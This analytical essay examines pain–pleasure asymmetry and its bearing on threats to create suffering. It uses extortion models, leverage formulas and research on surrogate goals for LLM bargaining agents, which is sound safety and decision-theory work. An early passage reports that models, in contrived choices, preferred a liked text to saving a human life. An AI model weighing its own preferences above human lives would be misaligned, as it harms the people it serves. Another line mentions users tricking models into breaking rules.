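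Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, showed 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as the model's own, and asked which had made the model "more happy / less sad". They used the answers to score different kinds of conversation and estimated a zero point between good and bad ones. The highest score listed on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website is +2.30, for positive personal reflection, and the lowest is −1.63, for users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Taken at face value, the best kind of conversation is further from neutral than the worst, which is the opposite of peak asymmetry. However, these scores are for common kinds of conversation, not extremes, and raising the zero point by 0.4 would reverse the result.

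Ren and colleagues also searched for inputs that models would like as much as possible, which they call euphorics. In contrived choices, models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life. Reversing the procedure's goal produced "dysphorics", which models dislike as much as possible. The researchers warn against making more of these without broad support from the research community. These results suggest that much the same method can produce strong liking and strong disliking in current models. They don't show that the two are equally strong, or that a model feels either.

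Williams (2026) reviews these studies in *Do bots feel bad?* and argues that the states might not be functional pleasure and pain. They could be preferences, judgements about what is good, or part of playing a character. For instance, the pattern Han and colleagues found might track whether a model is reaching its goals, and a calm chess player can track who is winning without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

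Williams also finds a gap that is particularly important for comparing suffering and pleasure. Ren and colleagues let models end conversations, and models were more likely to end the ones with low scores, the equivalent of escaping pain. But the researchers didn't test whether models would try to prolong or repeat conversations with high scores, which would be the equivalent of seeking pleasure.

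Even a complete set of tests on language models would not fully show how designed minds differ from evolved ones, because these models learn from human writing. If people write about agony more vividly than about bliss, a model could pick up the imbalance from the text. A model could also learn a tidy scale from good to bad because people often write as if there were one. A mind that learned without human text would be a better test of Shulman's argument, though it would be harder to question about its feelings.

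## What a pain-pleasure asymmetry would mean for threats to create suffering

Dolorium would not help its makers survive or spread, but someone might still make it to put pressure on others. In the comments on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Hedonic Treader imagined a powerful group that wants to produce as much pleasure as possible. A rival could demand some of the group's resources and threaten to make dolorium if the group refused. The same threat would have no effect on a group that cared only about its own survival. Threats to create suffering would therefore work best in futures with a lot of hedonium.

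### How a threat differs from a trade

A threat is a commitment to do harm, whereas *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014) defines a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent for going along with one's wishes. Promises make trade possible. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik) gives the example of a contest between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to reduce the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, worth 100 to it, each can expect 50. But if they agree to keep the animals the first side values most and remove much of the suffering the second side objects to, each might get 60 for certain.

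*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and she has $11,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500.

Alice and Bob both do better if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, just as both sides of a trade do better than if they had not traded. This is extortion because of how those outcomes compare with the default, in which Alice makes no demand and both keep their $10,000. According to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the extorter must do best when the victim surrenders. Compared with the default, surrender must leave the victim worse off, and carrying out the threat must leave both worse off.

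People have to keep a promise only if it works, whereas they have to carry out a threat only if it fails (Schelling, 1980). Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to provide the excess, while making a threat larger than necessary usually adds no burden because the other side gives in.

### The argument that a few threats could cancel most value

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

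A footnote to Forethought's essay gives an example in which executed threats take up 1 per cent of all resources. The future then loses at most two percentage points of its value if good and bad count equally, but it is worse than nothing if bad counts a hundred times as much as good.

These figures follow from a simple model. Let v be the value of using one unit of resources well, and d the disvalue of using one unit to carry out a threat, both judged by the same moral view. Computation has the same price for either purpose. If a share f of resources goes to executed threats and the rest is used well, each unit is worth on average

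(1 − f)v − fd,

which is zero when

f = v / (v + d).

| d/v | Share spent on executed threats that cancels all value | Value left if the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.99% | −1% |

The model optimistically assumes that all the other resources produce something good. If only a tenth of them do and the rest produce nothing, the shares in the middle column fall to 9.1, 0.99 and 0.1 per cent. Wasting nine-tenths of the other resources therefore makes a future as vulnerable to threats as a tenfold increase in d/v would.

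The model also assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider moral views on which it doesn't. Suppose that each 1 per cent of resources can produce 100 units of good or 100 units of bad, but a future's total value can't exceed +100. If 1 per cent goes to executed threats, the other 99 per cent produces 9,900 units of good, which leaves 9,800 after subtracting the bad, so the future still reaches the maximum. If d/v is 100 instead of 1, the same 1 per cent produces 10,000 units of bad and the total is −100.

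Some views instead limit the good and the bad separately before adding them up. If good can't exceed +100 and bad can't go below −100, the same 1 per cent of threats brings the total to zero even when d equals v. If only the good is limited, more threats make the total negative. On these views, threats can remove all of a future's value even if there is no difference between pain and pleasure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied threats in depth, and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* MacAskill puts the expected value of the future comfortably above 1 per cent of the best achievable, but he sets aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that they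 left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. Their optimism about trade therefore doesn't account for the worst outcomes that threats could cause.

### How much a target would concede

Leverage is how much a threatener can extract for each unit of resources it commits to a threat. It has an upper limit if the target cares only about the outcome. Suppose the threatener commits r units, which would do rd of harm. The target believes the threatener will do this harm with probability p if the target refuses, and with probability q even if the target complies. Handing over c units costs the target cv, so complying is worthwhile only if cv + qrd is no more than prd. The largest concession is therefore

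c = (p − q) × r × d/v.

If d/v is 10, p is 60 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the target would give up as many as five units for each unit behind the threat. If q were also 60 per cent, the target would give up nothing, because complying would not make it safer. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, similarly says that coercion requires at least an implicit assurance that the victim can avoid the harm by complying.

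In his earlier book, Schelling asks how credible a threat must be to work. Suppose that, compared with complying, the target gains 1 by defying an empty threat and loses X by defying a real one. The threat works if the chance that it is real is above 1/(1 + X). This threshold is 10 per cent when X is 9 and 1 per cent when X is 99. If the harm is great enough, a threat can work even when the target thinks it is probably empty.

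A high d/v also makes threats easier to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. When suffering takes fewer resources to create, a threatener gives up less by carrying out a threat of a given size. But threats don't depend on this. Slantchev rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the person who carries it out.

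The threatener's own costs show how d/v affects whether threats pay. Suppose q is zero, the threatener asks for just under the largest concession, and it values the resources it gains as much as those it commits. If a share s of targets comply, the average gain is s × pr × d/v. The average loss, from carrying out threats against targets that refuse, is (1 − s) × pr. Threats pay when

s > v / (v + d).

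This is the same fraction as before. When d/v is 1, more than half of targets have to comply for threats to be profitable. When it is 100, threats would be profitable even if 98 of every 100 targets refused, and the threatener might then have to carry out most of its threats.

### Cheaper threats are not necessarily worse ones

The table above treats f as fixed, but a threatener would need fewer resources to do the same harm if d/v were higher. Suppose the target has 10 units to give and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the threatener will carry out the threat after a refusal. To extract all 10, the threatener has to threaten harm as great as the good that 20 units of resources could do. Causing that much harm takes 20 units when d/v is 1, 2 units when it is 10 and 0.2 units when it is 100. If the threatener carries out the threat, the harm is the same in all three cases.

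A higher d/v therefore increases the total harm only if it leads to more threats, or to larger ones than necessary. More threats seem likely, since some that would have been unprofitable become profitable. It is less clear whether they would also be larger. Schelling shows that if threats have a fixed chance of failing, the threatener should make the smallest one that works. A threat might fail because the threatener has misjudged the target or because the target never receives the message. However, this argument depends on how much the threatener loses when a threat fails. Someone who doesn't mind the suffering and can create it for a fifth of a unit has little reason to create less.

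People sometimes carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. In an experiment reported in *Credible Threats* (2025), letting one side send messages increased costly punishment, and the threats also deterred opponents from taking advantage. The paper attributes this to anger that depends on what people believe and expect. An agent without anything like anger might make fewer credible threats of this kind, or find another way to be believed, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often future agents would carry out their threats.

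### Four ways an asymmetry could affect leverage

Suppose one unit of resources can make either 100 units of pleasure or 100 units of suffering, and the target gives them equal weight. Then d/v is 1. If the same resources could make 500 units of suffering, d/v would be 5. This difference depends on whether H equals D, which is a separate question from peak asymmetry.

Damage is generally easy to cause, which is one reason to expect suffering to be easy to create, but this doesn't show that D exceeds H when a threatener has to create the minds that would suffer. *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* quotes Schelling's observation that a house takes years of labour to build but anyone with matches can burn it down in an hour. Burning the house takes little effort because someone else has already built it, whereas a person who creates new minds to make them suffer has to do the building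 too. Schelling's observation applies better to minds that already exist.

The effort of designing suffering minds affects leverage differently, because the threatener may have to design them before anyone believes the threat, and it then loses those resources even if the target gives in. Suppose d/v is 10, design takes nine units of resources, and the threat is certain to be carried out if the target refuses. A threatener that commits one more unit can extract ten, the same as the total it has used and committed. One that commits 1,000 more can extract 10,000, or about 9.9 for each unit used or committed, so difficult design protects targets mainly from small threateners.

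Moral weight can raise d/v even if every mind's pains and pleasures are equally strong and take the same resources to create. A target that counts suffering ten times as much as pleasure would give up ten units of pleasure to prevent one unit of suffering. The threatener only has to know about this view, not share it. Suffering-focused groups are therefore especially exposed to such threats. But how much value the executed threats destroy depends on the values of whoever is judging the future, and an observer who weighs suffering and pleasure equally would use a d/v of 1.

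Loss aversion doesn't in itself increase leverage, because handing over resources is a loss too. If Vera gives losses double weight, the threatened harm and the payment that would prevent it both count twice as much, so lambda cancels out. Loss aversion may even come with less willingness to pay, because in prospect theory each additional dollar lost usually matters less than the one before. Suppose that if Vera refuses a demand, there is an even chance that someone will destroy $100 of her money. If she weighs losses in proportion to their size, she will pay up to $50 to prevent this. If her displeasure instead grows with the square root of the loss, an even chance of losing $100 counts as half of 10, or 5, so she will pay only up to $25, whose square root is 5. Estimates of lambda from coin tosses therefore can't simply be multiplied into d/v. An artificial agent bargaining for Vera also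 need not be loss averse.

### When the evolved range matters

Peak asymmetry affects d/v most directly when the same kind of mind would experience both the pleasure and the suffering. Suppose people could copy Vera's mind, and that a copy takes the same computation whether it is in agony at −90 or in bliss at +30. If one unit of resources runs one copy, v is 30, d is 90 and d/v is 3. Suppose also that one unit can run designed minds that feel 3,000 units of either pleasure or suffering. The ratio then depends on which minds each side uses:

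| What the target would make | What the threatener would make | d/v |
|---|---|---|
| Happy copies of Vera | Suffering copies of Vera | 3 |
| Happy designed minds | Suffering designed minds | 1 |
| Happy copies of Vera | Suffering designed minds | 100 |
| Happy designed minds | Suffering copies of Vera | 0.03 |

When both sides use designed minds, Vera's hedonic range doesn't affect the ratio. The third row has by far the highest ratio, even though the designed minds are symmetrical, because the target insists on pleasures that take a lot of resources while the threatener uses the most efficient suffering available. Even if Vera's best pleasure were +90, so that she had no peak asymmetry, the ratio would still be 33. A group that wants a galaxy of ordinary happy human lives could therefore be far more vulnerable to threats than one that wants hedonium.

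This depends on what the target believes and cares about. If it doubts that designed minds can feel anything, or gives their suffering less weight, d is lower. It may also care most about particular people or animals. The threatener then gains little from using more efficient minds, and the evolved range matters again. A threatener that can choose will presumably threaten whatever the target most wants to prevent.

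The asymmetry could also raise d/v indirectly, even when no evolved mind is at risk. If evolution gave people stronger pains than pleasures, and this led them to give suffering more moral weight, the target of a threat could apply that weight to designed minds too.

### Promises of great pleasure

Another commenter asked Hedonic Treader whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Nobody replied in the thread, but part of the answer follows from the model. Suppose a group promises to spend ten units making hedonium for a target that values it. If the target could make the same hedonium itself with ten units, it will give the group no more than ten in return, so the group gains nothing. If the group instead makes a fully credible threat to spend ten units on dolorium, and d/v is 1, it can also extract ten units. When the target complies, the group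 doesn't have to carry out the threat, so it keeps the ten units it committed as well.

Threats can therefore be more profitable than promises even without an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. An asymmetry would increase the difference, and so would loss aversion in the target. If Vera's lambda is 2, she will pay at most $50 for a promised gain of $100, because the payment is a loss and counts double. She will pay up to $100 to avoid a certain loss of $100, because loss aversion cancels out when she is only comparing one loss with another.

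But promises do better when the two sides want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future where most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies within reach, both can get nearly everything they want. The gains from this trade could be far larger than anything the minority could get through threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such gains are much less likely when both groups want as many resources as possible.

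Reputation also favours promises over threats in many settings. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a successful deal encourages others to offer deals, while a threat can end future trade with its target. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* adds that if people who threaten to walk away from negotiations become known for ruining deals, others offer them fewer and worse ones. Extortion is harder to resist than a threat to walk away, because the target can't escape a threat to create suffering by dealing with someone else.

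A threat to withhold something good falls between the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about such threats because they think a threatener usually gets more leverage with the same resources by threatening harm. In the model this is true if d exceeds v, so they partly assume the asymmetry in question. They also note that the law today protects people less from someone who refuses to do a great deal of good than from someone who threatens harm.

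### Targets that refuse on principle

The model's largest concession applies to a single threat, but giving in can invite others. In the button example, paying $1,000 to save $10,000 looks sensible. But if Bob's payment leads ten other people to demand $1,000 each, and he pays them too, he loses $11,000 and would have done better to refuse. If the harm were $1 million, it would take about a thousand such demands to make refusing the better choice. A high d/v therefore makes a policy of refusal harder to keep in any one case.

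Governments have found it hard to refuse to give in to threats even when the stakes were much smaller. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the major Western powers signed a commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain have kept it.

Refusal works best when the threatener believes in advance that the target will refuse, because then it has no reason to make the threat. If the threatener doesn't believe this, both sides may end up with the outcome they wanted to avoid. Better prediction doesn't clearly solve this problem. If two agents could simulate each other perfectly, the target might never give in, and the threatener might therefore never threaten. But the threatener might instead commit to carrying out the threat, and the target might foresee this and give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution.

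Refusal by most targets may also not be enough to deter threats. At a d/v of 100, threats can be worth making if slightly more than one target in 100 gives in, as long as the threatener can't tell in advance which targets will. If it can tell, it will threaten only those targets, so a group that reliably refuses protects itself but not everyone else.

### Whether institutions could prevent threats

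Retaliation can make threats less profitable. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and costs Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000. Bob's loss per dollar Alice loses falls from $20 to $4.40. But if she presses her button anyway, both lose more than they would have without Bob's button.

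Extortion destroys value on average, so most groups should support general measures against it as long as they don't know whether they will be making threats or receiving them. But each group would prefer others to do the work. Groups that give suffering great weight have the most to gain from these measures, so they may have to do more than their share. They benefit if other people object to extortion itself and not just to particular harms, because then even a group with unusual values gets some protection.

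Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that law alone would be enough to prevent such threats. Today's legal systems ban many kinds of blackmail and threats of violence, but none bans every threat that could destroy value. It is hard to decide which threats to ban, since a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically a threat of harm, yet most people benefit from it. Advanced AI could make contracts far more reliable, which would help groups trade, but the same ability to make binding commitments could also make threats more believable.

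Surrogate goals are meant to make executed threats harmless rather than prevent them. The target gives its agent another goal, such as preventing someone from burning money, and makes the agent care about this as much as about the harm a threatener would otherwise choose. The threatener can then threaten to burn its own money at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses, the threatener burns the money and nobody suffers. In the model, the threatener has the same leverage as before, but d falls to zero for anyone judging the future.

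Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this with language models in 101 scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and the goal was for the model to give in equally often to both. Training the model on examples worked much better than instructing it, and a three-step method worked about as well as training. The first prompt detected a threat to burn money, the second translated it into the ordinary threat, and the third obtained the model's response without mentioning surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

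These scenarios only let a model give in or refuse, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A real threatener would also have to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate as much as the original. Even then, the threatener would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both would work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. That would give the threatener a reason to switch, but if it made the original threat anyway, the agent would be more likely to refuse and the suffering would be more likely to happen.
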